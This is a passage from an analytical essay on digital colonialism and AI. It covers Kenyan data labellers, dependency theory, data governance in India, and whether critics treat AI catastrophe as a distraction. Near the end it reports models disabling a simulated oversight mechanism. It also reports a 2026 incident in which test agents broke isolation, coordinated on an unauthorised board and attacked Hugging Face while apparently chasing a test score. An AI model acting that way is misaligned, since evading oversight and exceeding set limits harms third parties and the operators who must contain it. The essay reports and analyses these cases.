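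Common Voice is also an American foundation's project, so it reduces one kind of dependence but involves another. Its openness has a drawback too, since Google is as free to use the recordings as a start-up in Mombasa is. Te Hiku, the Māori broadcaster, kept its archive away from large firms for this reason. The better policy probably depends on whether neglect or appropriation is the greater threat to a language, and for most African languages today I would guess it is neglect.

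### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* magazine that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic. A language model trained on text from the internet will repeat some of the worst things on it, so OpenAI wanted a second system to recognise descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. That system had to learn from passages that people had read and labelled. From November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages for labelling to Sama, an outsourcing company with headquarters in San Francisco and staff in Nairobi.

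About three dozen people did the labelling. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under contracts worth roughly $200,000 in total, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said that its rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and other costs. The workers' pay was ordinary by local standards, as the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour, but their job included reading about the rape of children. Several workers told Perrigo that the work had scarred them. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate pilot project in which it collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Some of the labellers lost their jobs, and others moved to work that paid less.

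The workers got no share in what they had helped to make. This fits quite well with Mhlambi's comparison to neo-colonial trade and Hao's point that people pay for products built with their own labour.

The Sama case is weaker evidence that Kenya depends on OpenAI. A $200,000 contract makes no difference to a national economy, and the filter was for OpenAI's benefit. The dependence was in the labour market, where workers needed the wage and OpenAI could look for labellers elsewhere. If Kenya alone required higher pay and proper counselling, Sama could move the work to Uganda or India, where it also had staff. Several countries would have to agree on the same standards, much as exporters of a raw material have sometimes tried to agree on a price.

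### Latin America: dependency and coloniality

Latin American economists developed a theory of dependence decades before the debate over foreign AI firms. The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued in 1949 that the prices of raw materials tend to fall relative to those of manufactured goods. A country that exports coffee and imports tractors must then sell more and more coffee to buy the same tractor. Prebisch wanted such countries to build their own industry. Later dependency theorists, including Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto, added that some local elites profit from dependence and help sustain it.

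A guest on the podcast *Computer Says Maybe* connects these theories with current debates about digital sovereignty, since sovereignty is one opposite of dependence. Renata Avila Pinto, a Guatemalan lawyer, linked dependence to technology firms in 2018. According to Couldry and Mejias, she described how the firms' tools make Southern countries dependent, influence their politics, and allow surveillance of their populations.

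Aníbal Quijano worked on dependency in the 1960s, but he came to think that economics could not explain why colonial hierarchies survived independence. Colonisers had sorted people into races, assigned each race different kinds of work, and treated European knowledge as the only real knowledge. Newly independent states kept much of this system, and Quijano called what remained "coloniality". In his view, a country could build a tractor factory and coloniality would still persist there if the government dismissed Indigenous farmers' knowledge of the soil as superstition.

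Paola Ricaurte, who teaches at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, applies Quijano's idea to data. Her 2019 article *Data Epistemologies, The Coloniality of Power, and Resistance* criticises the common assumptions that data reflect reality, that analysing them produces the most valuable knowledge, and that the results lead to better decisions. When governments and firms act on these assumptions, she argues, they push aside other ways of knowing and the people who live by them.

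In *Ethics for the majority world* (2022), Ricaurte describes how AI can cause violence on a large scale. Her definition of violence includes poverty, environmental damage and the destruction of knowledge as well as physical injury. In her account, firms and states first turn people's lives into data, which dispossesses them. They then use algorithms to classify and govern those people. Finally, they automate decisions, so no particular person is responsible when someone gets hurt.

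A project in Salta, a northern province of Argentina, shows what she means. In 2018 the provincial government announced that it was working with Microsoft on a system to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. The system ranked the girls by risk, using data that officials had collected on poor households, including ethnicity, disability and whether there was hot water in the bathroom. Officials didn't have to ask the girls about sex education or abuse, and they could blame the system if the ranking was wrong.

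Prebisch would have had little objection if Salta's own programmers had built the system on the province's own servers, but Ricaurte would still object, because the province would be looking at poor girls in the same way. This is the main difference between the older dependency theorists and the scholars who build on Quijano, and it means that local industry can't be the whole remedy for Ricaurte.

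The case also creates a difficulty for Ricaurte. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires used sound data analysis to show that the system's reported accuracy was inflated, partly because its makers had tested it on data almost identical to its training data. Ricaurte can accept this finding, since she wants different data practices, not an end to data, but it suggests that at least some of the harm comes from bad statistics rather than from statistics as such.

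Ricaurte has tried to put her alternative into practice through the Latin American hub of the Feminist AI Research Network. The network supported AymurAI, a tool that the Argentine group DataGénero built to help criminal courts publish data about gender-based violence. It uses the same kind of technology as Salta's system, but here the courts have to disclose information. In a 2024 keynote summarised in Accel AI's *Decolonizing AI*, Ricaurte also argued that training AI systems uses a great deal of energy and that the environmental harm falls hardest on communities already vulnerable to climate change.

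Ricaurte, Couldry and Mejias also founded Tierra Común, a network of activists and scholars who want to decolonise data. Mhlambi says it meets about once a month, publishes newsletters and plans workshops. Tierra Común and Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab organised the conversation in which Nyabola and Siminyu spoke, and published translations in Spanish and Kiswahili. Some of the African and Latin American arguments are therefore similar because the scholars talk to each other, so their agreement is not entirely independent evidence.

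María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord questioned in 2019 whether the theory of data colonialism fits Latin America. They argued that the region's digital infrastructure was too underdeveloped for data collection to spread there as it had in Europe and North America. Couldry and Mejias reply that China went from little data collection to a great deal in less than half a century, and that American firms are helping to build the missing connections. Their reply is fair as a forecast, but it implies that data colonialism may reach cities like São Paulo long before Andean villages.

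### South Asia: data as wealth, and the state as partner

Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change, a non-governmental organisation in Bengaluru, treat data mainly as an economic resource. For example, a woman who sells spices through an online marketplace sees only her own sales, while the marketplace has records of what everyone sold, at what price and to whom. It can use these records, including hers, to launch a cheaper brand that puts her out of business. A privacy law would not protect her, because the useful information is about the market rather than about her.

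*Governing the Resource of Data* (2022) proposes governing data as a "semi-commons". People who generate data together would keep a collective claim to it, and firms could use it only on conditions that served the public. Ricaurte might well find this too accepting, since it treats data as a resource, as the firms do, and differs over who should benefit. But the proposal is specific enough for a government to write into law.

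India came close to trying a version of this. In 2020 a government committee, whose members included Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change, proposed giving communities rights over data that do not identify individuals and requiring firms to share some of these data. A city might then demand a taxi app's traffic records to plan its bus routes. But a city's passengers cannot negotiate as a body. The committee wanted trustees to act for communities, and a trustee could be a government agency, so in practice the state might end up holding the community's claim.

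Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar at Yale Law School who previously taught in Delhi, argues in her chapter *AI and the Global South* (2020) that there are many "Souths", because the term now covers marginalised people anywhere, including in rich countries. She warns that AI systems may discriminate against such people, exclude them or suit them badly, and that the harm is worse where people have no institution to complain to. She wants developers to design for each context, and relies on international human rights law to restrain them.

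Arun's account explains Huduma Namba better than a theory about foreign firms does, because it lets us say that Kenya's government was treating some Kenyans as a Global South within the country. Her remedy is weaker because, as she recognises, the people AI is most likely to harm often can't get to court, and a right they can't enforce gives a company little reason to change its design.

The most recent of these texts also criticises the state most harshly. Vijay K. Tiwari, who teaches law in Kolkata, and Kaif Siddiqui, a doctoral scholar in Hyderabad, wrote about "AI colonialism" in The Wire, an Indian news site, after India hosted the AI Impact Summit in 2026. They compare the data centres that firms promised to build in India with a 1991 World Bank memo in which Lawrence Summers called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in low-wage countries "impeccable". Summers later said the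 passage was ironic. Tiwari and Siddiqui think technology firms are following that logic in earnest, as communities in richer countries begin to refuse data centres.

These critics say the firms take land, water and electricity but create few permanent jobs. India's government helps the firms, for instance with a 20-year tax holiday. The critics fear that data centres will be built near Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system, and tribal communities, whose objections officials find easy to ignore. They also ask whether India is helping to build the AI coding tools that will destroy its own software industry. They call on marginalised people to resist and on Southern countries to show solidarity with one another.

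Tiwari and Siddiqui present the point about Dalits as a fear, and they name no data centre where it has come true. On jobs, they cite "multiple studies" without identifying them. But the argument about caste doesn't depend on AI colonialism being new. Indian governments have often put dams and mines where poor people lived, and they would probably choose sites for data centres the same way.

### Is the home government a victim or a partner?

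The regional accounts are easier to reconcile on what firms take than on who is responsible. They all cover some combination of labour, money and data, and a writer who leaves one out can usually add it without changing her theory. Ricaurte's claim that people lose authority over knowledge is harder to add to the others, because all of Gurumurthy and Chami's demands could be met while officials still saw citizens only as data.

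Birhane mostly blames Western corporations. Nhemachena, Hlabangane and Kaundjua, who write about Big Data in Africa, name two centres of power, North America and China. Their account better explains the cameras in Harare. Tiwari and Siddiqui identify the firms as American but say an Indian government invites them in.

Birhane's own evidence suggests that African governments are often partners too. The Kenyan government owns a large part of Safaricom, and the Zimbabwean government wanted the facial recognition. She still asks governments to protect people's rights, since only they can pass the laws. Adams takes a similar risk when she drafts policy for the African Union. This evidence fits the view of Cardoso and Faletto, who expected local elites to benefit from dependence.

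The term "dependence" can hide a conflict inside a country. When a government signs a contract with a foreign firm, the country may become more dependent while the officials who signed become more powerful. On this view, Nyabola's campaign makes sense because Kenyans needed a word for what their own government was doing before they could bargain with anyone over their data.

Many scholars who make these arguments have worked in the North. Birhane wrote in Dublin, Mhlambi held fellowships at Harvard and Stanford, and Arun is at Yale. Ricaurte, Gurumurthy, Chami, Tiwari and Siddiqui write from the countries they discuss. The second group seems to say more about local officials and law, but with so few authors this could easily be chance.

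### Arora's objection

Payal Arora, an Indian anthropologist at Utrecht University, thinks that critics of technology too often describe people in the Global South as victims. In *The Next Billion Users* (2019), she reports that poor young people go online for much the same reasons as rich ones: to flirt, play games, watch films and show off. Development agencies had expected them to look up crop prices. Her later book, *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024), argues that many of them are hopeful about technology and don't have the privilege of being as gloomy as Western commentators. Antonio Casilli, who is based in Paris, has made a related complaint. According to Couldry and Mejias, he criticises crude talk of digital colonialism as "orientalism", because it treats formerly colonised countries as unable to change or act.

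Birhane and Mhlambi can answer part of Arora's objection. A teenager in Lagos may enjoy WhatsApp every day and still have no other way to reach her friends if Meta starts charging for it. What she could do if the terms got worse determines how dependent she is, however much she enjoys the app. The accounts also don't all portray people as passive. Masakhane's researchers and Nyabola, with her playing cards, are doing what Arora says critics overlook.

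Her objection has more force against the remedies. If Africa cut off the large foreign firms, as in Mhlambi's extreme case, the teenager would lose something she values and might wait years for a worse replacement. A scholar who wants to free her from dependence would first need to ask how much she is willing to give up. None of these scholars reports having done so, although Birhane's own rule is that people affected by a decision should take part in making it.

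## Do the main texts on digital colonialism discuss loss of control over AI?

The main texts on digital colonialism mostly don't discuss loss of control over AI. They focus on dependence on foreign firms, which people control, and rarely consider an AI system that nobody directs. Of five texts from 2020 to 2026, one briefly discusses misalignment, one rejects talk of AI catastrophe, and one mentions neither. The other two are Mejias and Couldry's *Data Grab* and a 2026 article in *AI and Society*, and it isn't clear from their published summaries whether they discuss loss of control.

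### Five texts

*Decolonial AI*, the paper on "algorithmic coloniality", is the oldest of these texts and goes furthest in discussing loss of control. In it, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) devote a paragraph to technical AI safety. They describe what safety researchers call misalignment, then ask whose values a system should match and who has the power to put those values into it. They also want people to discuss "social safety" alongside technical safety. They don't define the phrase, but it probably covers cases like a program that looks for welfare fraud, which might do exactly what the ministry wants and still endanger the people it accuses.

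Mohamed and colleagues discuss how an AI system's values can fail to match people's, but they don't ask whether anyone could stop such a system. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, whose safety researchers had described the same mismatch in 2018 and listed the ability to interrupt a system as a separate problem.

They come closer to discussing loss of control when they criticise the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines that AI researchers and others drew up in California in 2017. In their view, the guidelines concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of what a person can). They call both "critical issues" but say the drafters ignored whose values would count and who would be hurt first, which in matters of peace and security means people in conflict zones in developing countries. This criticism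 is slightly unfair, because the 23 principles also call for AI to benefit as many people as possible, though the drafters didn't explain who would ensure this.

*Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024), written at Utrecht University, is much more hostile. Mollema takes "disenclosure" from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, who uses it to mean bringing down the borders that colonial rule put up around land, bodies and minds. Mollema wants to bring down similar borders in AI, such as the assumption that Western knowledge is universal.

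He uses the phrase "falsely justificatory narratives" for both the promise that AI will save humanity and the call to spend all research money on stopping AI from wreaking havoc. He objects that people who tell these stories look far ahead, draw more investment into an industry whose colonial harms continue in the meantime, and try to reduce future suffering while ignoring suffering that already exists. He adds, with admitted sarcasm, that the people sounding the alarm are mostly white Northerners who fear for their own hegemony.

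None of these objections shows that AI can't escape human control, since a story can attract investors and also be true. Mollema also claims that AI isn't really intelligent, and that its decisions come from "human relations of power" rather than from a mysterious black box. If he is right, that matters more than the other objections. When a system stops a family's benefits, he would have us look for the officials who bought it and the people whose records trained it. This is good advice about benefits, but it doesn't hold for everything an AI system does, since nobody with power over the coin-collecting agent wanted it to walk past the coin.

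Mollema also invokes "recent calls to slow the development" of language models, because he wants time to repair the environmental damage. The best-known such call, an open letter of March 2023, gave the risk of losing control of our civilisation as one reason for a pause. Mollema therefore agrees about slowing development with people whose fears he dismisses.

*The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), by Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke in Africa Is a Country, sorts African debate about AI by the picture of the continent it assumes. None of the pictures it lists involves AI escaping human control. In one, which Nyamnjoh and Timcke find in the African Union's AI strategy, Africa uses AI to leap past the slow stages of industrialisation. In others, the continent is exposed to surveillance, drained of labour and minerals, or struggling for authority over its own infrastructure.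 The list also includes Africa as a source of moral ideas such as ubuntu and as a place of improvised adaptation.

This omission is informative because Nyamnjoh and Timcke set out to describe what other people are arguing about, not only to give their own views. If their account is accurate, loss of control is missing from most African debate, not just from their essay. But their account may have gaps, and it doesn't deny the risk. When they describe the fear of surveillance, they write that the issue is "not only future risk", which allows for future risk as well.

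Timcke had earlier borrowed the term "align" from safety research, where it means making a system pursue the goals people give it. According to a summary of his 2023 article on Africa Is a Country's *AI* page, people can choose to "align AI" with human rights, or with private property and exploitation. Timcke assumes that alignment is possible and asks who will choose the goals. The same page lists an outright dismissal, Richard Seymour's *The extinction pitch*, from September 2026.

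Most readers will expect to find *Data Grab*, by Mejias and Couldry, here. The British publisher's description covers surveillance, discrimination and the exploitation of labour. The American publisher's description mentions regulatory concerns about AI, but only as further evidence of the large firms' influence. The notes to *The Threat of Data Colonialism*, an interview with Mejias and Couldry on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, link to an article on why we shouldn't trust Geoffrey Hinton's assessment of AI. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has warned that AI may escape human control. The podcast's host, Paris Marx, wrote the article, so it isn't evidence of what the guests think.

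Even less is public about *AI ethics through a decolonial lens* (2026). According to its abstract, the paper offers a "theoretical scaffold" for an AI ethics that starts from the Global South and doesn't simply copy Northern frameworks. Such an ethics may or may not address loss of control over AI.

| Text | Basis for the entry | Autonomous or misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and colleagues, 2020 | Whole main text | Misalignment discussed; escape from control absent |
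| Mollema, 2024 | Whole main text | Dismissed |
| Mejias and Couldry, *Data Grab*, 2024 | Publishers' descriptions | Not established |
| *AI ethics through a decolonial lens*, 2026 | End of the abstract | Not established |
| Africa Is a Country (Nyamnjoh and Timcke), 2026 | Essay as far as its discussion of ubuntu | Absent |

### Couldry's next book

Couldry's *Predatory AI*, the second volume of a trilogy called *Humanising the Future*, isn't out yet. One bookseller lists the hardback for about 26 November 2026, and another expects the paperback on 17 December.

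According to the publisher's announcement, Couldry's book describes a bad social contract in which people would give corporations their "cognitive resources" and, with them, the power to decide where the human mind goes next. The book has chapters on work, education and art, and an introduction called "Saving the AI Industry, While Losing Our Mind". No chapter title refers to autonomous systems, so they are evidently not the book's subject, though a passage on them could still appear.

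A keynote that Couldry gave in October 2025 suggests why. According to *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence*, Bruns's (2025) notes from the conference, Couldry complained that AI is changing what societies count as knowledge and expertise with hardly any debate, while attention goes to "faraway and possibly unattainable" general AI. This is a mild form of the distraction argument. It is also the closest any of these sources comes to stating Couldry's view on advanced AI, although the account is secondhand.

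Even if the doubts about AGI are right, however, people could still lose control over AI. Passive loss of control comes from over-reliance, and it could happen with a collection of ordinary programs, none of them close to a general intelligence. Couldry says he is concerned with everyday and mundane uses of AI, which are the uses that could lead to a passive loss.

### What these authors fear losing

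Couldry has worried about a kind of loss of control since well before ChatGPT. Pirogan (2019), in *Colonised by data*, reports a November 2018 lecture in which Couldry drew on Hegel's idea of freedom as being "with oneself in the other". This means, roughly, that a person is free if she can deal with the people and things around her without ceasing to be herself. Couldry thought that constant tracking destroys this freedom. A woman who walks with a fitness tracker is never quite by herself, because a company is recording data about her for its own purposes.

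This fear has little in common with loss of control, and in one way it is the opposite. The tracker harms her because the company controls it. If the company lost that control and the tracker stopped sending data to anyone, she would get some of her privacy back.

Couldry also fears that people will hand their judgement to algorithms. In the lecture he said that lenders used to give poor borrowers better terms, but were replacing this practice with models of each person's past behaviour. He worried that judges and other public servants would lose the ability to decide for themselves, and gave the example of ShotSpotter, an American company whose chief executive refused to explain its algorithm when a judge asked. Pirogan describes the algorithm as a sentencing tool, but ShotSpotter is best known for sensors that detect gunfire, so either the lecture or the report has probably mixed up two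 companies. The worry doesn't depend on this example, because other American courts have used sentencing software whose makers kept the method secret.

By 2025 Couldry was describing a self-reinforcing process in which employers start to treat the use of AI as a core skill, workers spend their time correcting its substandard output, and the firm can use their questions and revisions as training data. He wondered whether this would lead to general deskilling. He also said, as Bruns records, that it is "not a revolution from above", because ordinary users willingly help it along.

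Other losses are collective. Couldry argued in 2018 that in the nineteenth century governments began to publish statistics about social conditions, which reformers could use against factory owners or dispute in public. Private companies now hold much of the equivalent knowledge, and outsiders can't check it. He said that if machines rather than people interpret the world, we will lose touch with the value of democracy. Mohamed and colleagues likewise want communities to have ways to "contest, redress and reverse" what a technology does to them. They were thinking of political institutions, but an engineer who wanted an off switch could agree with them.

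Nyamnjoh and Timcke write about the power of states to decide. They warn that "declaring authority is not the same as possessing material control", because a government may pass a data policy, as South Africa did in 2024, and still rent its cloud, models and consultants from abroad. They also doubt that a state will necessarily use its power to free anyone. They attribute material control to the owners of the cloud and don't ask whether owning it is enough to control what runs on it.

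### Someone is still in charge

In nearly all of these cases, control has passed to a company or a government. Mollema, for example, writes that SyRI, a Dutch system that searched government records for signs of fraud, burdened ethnic minorities with unfair debts and separated children from their parents. Those harms came from a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authority used its own risk model. In both cases, families could do very little about a decision a computer had helped make. But the government stopped using SyRI after a court in The Hague ruled against it in 2020.

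Although the families had lost control, the Dutch state still controlled SyRI. If SyRI had been out of control in the safety researchers' sense, the judges could have issued the same ruling, but the system would have kept running. Lawsuits, boycotts and new contracts work by putting pressure on someone who can change what the system does. In calling for citizens, consumers and workers to mobilise against Big Tech, Couldry assumes that a firm will be able to comply if the campaign succeeds.

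His account of deskilling makes this assumption less safe. The firms that sell AI also use it, and nothing in his argument exempts their staff. If the engineers at a large company let AI write and check most of its code for ten years, they might come to understand their systems as poorly as the deskilled judge understands the law. The company would still own everything, collect the fees and answer in court, but it might not be able to change what its systems did. Extended this way, Couldry's theory would lead to passive loss of control. He doesn't extend it, perhaps because he describes the whole process as "corporate capture", which implies that a corporation is in control.

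The resemblance is therefore close for judgement, weak for privacy and somewhere in between for collective power. A town that can't reverse a decision about its water supply is equally stuck whether a company refuses to change it or no one can correct the system. The townspeople would notice a difference only if they persuaded the company to reverse the decision.

### Why so little about loss of control?

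The date of writing explains less than one might expect about why some texts don't discuss loss of control over AI. Mohamed and colleagues submitted their paper in January 2020, when few people outside the field had used a large language model. Mollema submitted his in January 2024, after a year of public warnings about extinction. The 2020 paper has a sympathetic paragraph on misalignment, while the July 2026 essay doesn't discuss it. We would expect the reverse if authors were silent mainly because they wrote too early. Three texts can't establish a trend, but they are enough to show that timing isn't the only explanation.

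Academic training better explains which writers discuss loss of control. Couldry, a sociologist of media, insists that AI "needs to be interpreted sociologically". Sociologists look at what institutions do with a machine, and asking what the machine will do if it learns the wrong goal takes different training. Mohamed and Isaac, who had safety researchers as colleagues, knew the technical vocabulary and used it. Mollema complicates this explanation, since he wrote in a department of information and computing sciences. Training may determine whether an author takes up the subject, but not what they conclude about it.

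Many of these authors would say that they had more urgent things to write about. A Kenyan the police are already filming deserves an essayist's attention more than someone a rogue AI system might harm in 2035. That is a sensible reason to leave a topic out of an essay, but it doesn't justify Couldry's suggestion that general AI may be unattainable. That suggestion is a prediction about technology, and Bruns's notes record no argument for it.

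The most important reason is probably the theory itself, which treats machines as property without aims. Nyamnjoh and Timcke observe that each way of talking about AI in Africa centres on the duties or suffering of an "ethical subject". They name the state planner, the surveilled citizen, the dispossessed worker, the sovereign state and the person in a community, all of which are people or groups of people. An AI system can be a tool that one of them uses on another, but it has no role of its own. A writer who thinks in these terms will look for who profits from any harmful machine, and will usually find that someone does.

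This habit has served the critics well, because firms like to blame algorithms for decisions the firms made. It fails when an owner can't control what she owns. If a farmer's bull breaks through a fence, the farmer is responsible for the damage and may well have saved money on the fence, but establishing this won't stop the bull. The critics could extend their theory to cover such cases quite easily. They would have to accept that a system can behave in ways its owner didn't choose and can't prevent, but they wouldn't have to credit the system with consciousness or human motives.

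The conclusion of Couldry's keynote hints at extending the critique of digital colonialism to loss of control over AI. He quoted Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, on the need to imagine where our new techniques may lead us. In 1960 Wiener also warned that we might give a machine the wrong purpose and then be unable to interfere in time, but Couldry did not mention this warning, at least in Bruns's account.

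Authors who don't mention loss of control do not necessarily reject the risk. The 2026 International AI Safety Report leaves out bias and privacy, but this clearly doesn't mean its writers think AI is never biased. Similarly, Mohamed and colleagues call AGI safety a critical issue but write almost entirely about other things. Of the authors discussed here, only Mollema explicitly rejects the risk, and he mostly objects to how people use the story of losing control over AI.

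Mohamed and colleagues even have a category that could cover a loss of control over AI. They call it "ethics dumping", the practice of exporting risky or unethical work to places with weaker rules. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, which they say tried out its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017 before using them in the United States and Britain. (The dates fit Nigeria better, since Kenya voted after the American election of 2016.) The same definition would also cover a firm that tested an AI agent on a power grid in a country with no rules for such tests, and then found that it couldn't shut the agent down.

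## Why do some critics call AI catastrophe a distraction, and are they right?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic, resigned in protest at its approach to building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. He warned that such a system could escape human control and kill everyone. O'Connell's *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) reports that he put the probability at about 10 percent and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes critics of AI, mostly left-leaning ones, reflexively replying that the companies were just trying to scare people.

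Their reply draws on the distraction argument, which usually combines several claims, some much better than others.

### What the critics claim

Abeba Birhane, now at Trinity College Dublin, says in an eolas Magazine interview, *Ensuring responsible and ethical design for AI*, that describing AI as nearly superintelligent or dangerous attracts investment and urgency, but often draws them away from ethical, environmental and social concerns. She thinks regulators are making the same mistake by setting "compute thresholds", which impose duties on developers who use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model, when people need protection from discrimination and exploitation. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) predicts that readers will ask, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?"

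Other critics say the warnings help the firms, because investors may want to own part of a machine powerful enough to kill everyone. Lee Vinsel, of Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. A 2023 essay published in both Undark, an American magazine, and India's The Wire Science suggests another motive. Firms, it argues, give up less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm they are already doing.

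In her book *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao traces talk of AI catastrophe back to OpenAI's beginnings. Seymour (2026), in *The extinction pitch*, quotes from it a remark by Elon Musk, an early investor, that "Climate change is bad, but it's not going to kill everyone", whereas AI could. Seymour also says such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. But Hao also reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues at a private meeting that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. He had no investors to impress there, so her book is evidence that the fear was sincere, even if it also helped the company.

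Birhane and Timnit Gebru argue that people who treat AI as an independent actor overlook the humans behind it. Gebru, a computer scientist born in Ethiopia, founded the research institute DAIR in the United States. She told TIME that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and called this "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on". Birhane calls AI models "human through and through" because they depend on data that people produced and that underpaid workers, such as Sama's staff in Nairobi, clean and label.

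Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also ask whom the word "humanity" covers. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their 2024 paper on a group of movements popular among people who build AGI. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that its supporters use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability. Longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future, and on some of their calculations, a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than saving a million people from malaria now.

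Musk's remark about climate change shows what happens when people rank dangers by whether they could kill everyone. A drought that kills a million people in the Sahel ranks low because it doesn't threaten humanity's survival. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, say that what counts as a "worst case" for AI depends on culture, and give rogue AGI and a few firms' control over information as two possible examples. Their position is milder than that of Mollema's earlier paper, which dismissed fears of rogue AGI.

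Even if all of these claims are true, catastrophe might still deserve the attention it gets. To call it a distraction, the critics also need to claim that the danger is too small or too remote to justify that attention. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes this claim openly, saying that the evidence from 2023 to 2025 shows no sustained self-improvement by AI and no lethal misalignment that people couldn't correct.

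The second part of that evidence is weaker than it sounds, since we'd expect to see no lethal, uncorrectable misalignment before the first disaster. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people discuss risk in public, answers critics such as the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Its title refers to the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Critics therefore need to show that catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not just unlikely. The principle doesn't mean that we should fund research on every frightening story, because anyone can invent more of them.

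Birhane's evidence on this point is out of date. She said that models did badly at grade-school mathematics as the questions became more complex, and that claims of human-level intelligence lacked support. In September 2026 QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. She could still say that the model doesn't understand mathematics, but she can no longer cite poor test results as evidence that people have nothing to fear from it.

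### Seymour's case against machine goals

Seymour's essay is the fullest recent statement of the distraction argument. Africa Is a Country published it on 18 September 2026, but Seymour is a Northern Irish writer who lives in London, and his author page on the site, *Richard Seymour*, lists nothing else by him. Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, had published the same essay two days earlier as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Like the essay that The Wire Science and Undark both published, it shows that an editor in the South, or one who publishes about the South, found the argument worth running, but it isn't evidence of what African scholars think.

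He accepts that Coxon is sincere, as is Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. But he objects to the theory behind their fear, which holds that a misaligned AI system would have reasons to hide its goal, stay switched on and gather resources, because these things help with almost any goal.

Seymour replies that a large language model has no goals "any more than a thermostat or a motion detector does". It is a fixed function that runs only when someone uses it, and it has no inner life. When researchers say that a model wants something, they are adopting what philosophers call the intentional stance, describing a thing as if it had desires because the description predicts its behaviour. Seymour accepts this as a convenient way of speaking, but thinks it is a mistake to treat the supposed goal as a real cause and expect it to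 produce new goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

He is right that the new goals don't follow automatically. A chess program plays as if it wanted to win, but it never tries to stop anyone from closing the window. Whether a language model will resist shutdown has to be tested, and some of the results have been worrying, including those from experiments in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. Anyone monitoring such a model has the same problem whether it has a goal or only behaves as if it had one.

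Seymour's point about persistence applies to a model on its own, but less well to an agent. As he explains, OpenAI had connected its models to software that let them act in the world. Such software can save the results of one step and feed them into the next, so an agent can work at a task for hours even though the underlying function never changes.

### Did anything go rogue at Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had relaxed some of their safeguards for the test. The agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Seymour says, "The models did what they were instructed to do. Nothing went rogue." He says they inferred that Hugging Face had the solutions to their exercises and went to get them. He blames OpenAI, which he thinks was sloppy because it was competing with Anthropic.

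Two reports published in August make it hard to accept, as it stands, the claim that AI catastrophe is a distraction. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack.

METR, the testing organisation, investigated how the agents behaved. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but METR reported that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers, so it disagrees with Seymour about the motive as well.

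The agents had instructions to attack things, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Seymour quotes the writer Cal Newport, who says that breaking into servers is exactly the kind of thing such systems are designed to do. Even if he is right, something went wrong when the agents attacked a target that nobody had given them.

Seymour is right that the reports don't show agents "going rogue" in the sense of turning against human beings. The agents seem to have been chasing a good score. But hundreds of them did go rogue in the sense of acting outside the limits their operators had set. This still wasn't a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew, and regaining control did not prove extremely difficult. It was a smaller failure of the same type, and the agents didn't have to be conscious or hate people for it to happen.

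Seymour's emphasis on OpenAI's negligence is still useful. People decided to relax the safeguards and designed the isolation that failed, and a story about a machine that broke free could excuse them. But negligence and loss of control are compatible explanations, because cutting corners on containment to keep up with a rival is one of the most likely ways for people to lose control of AI. Most safety researchers would agree with Seymour that firms shouldn't be allowed to cut those corners.

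### Does fear of extinction displace other fears?

The claim about attention is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

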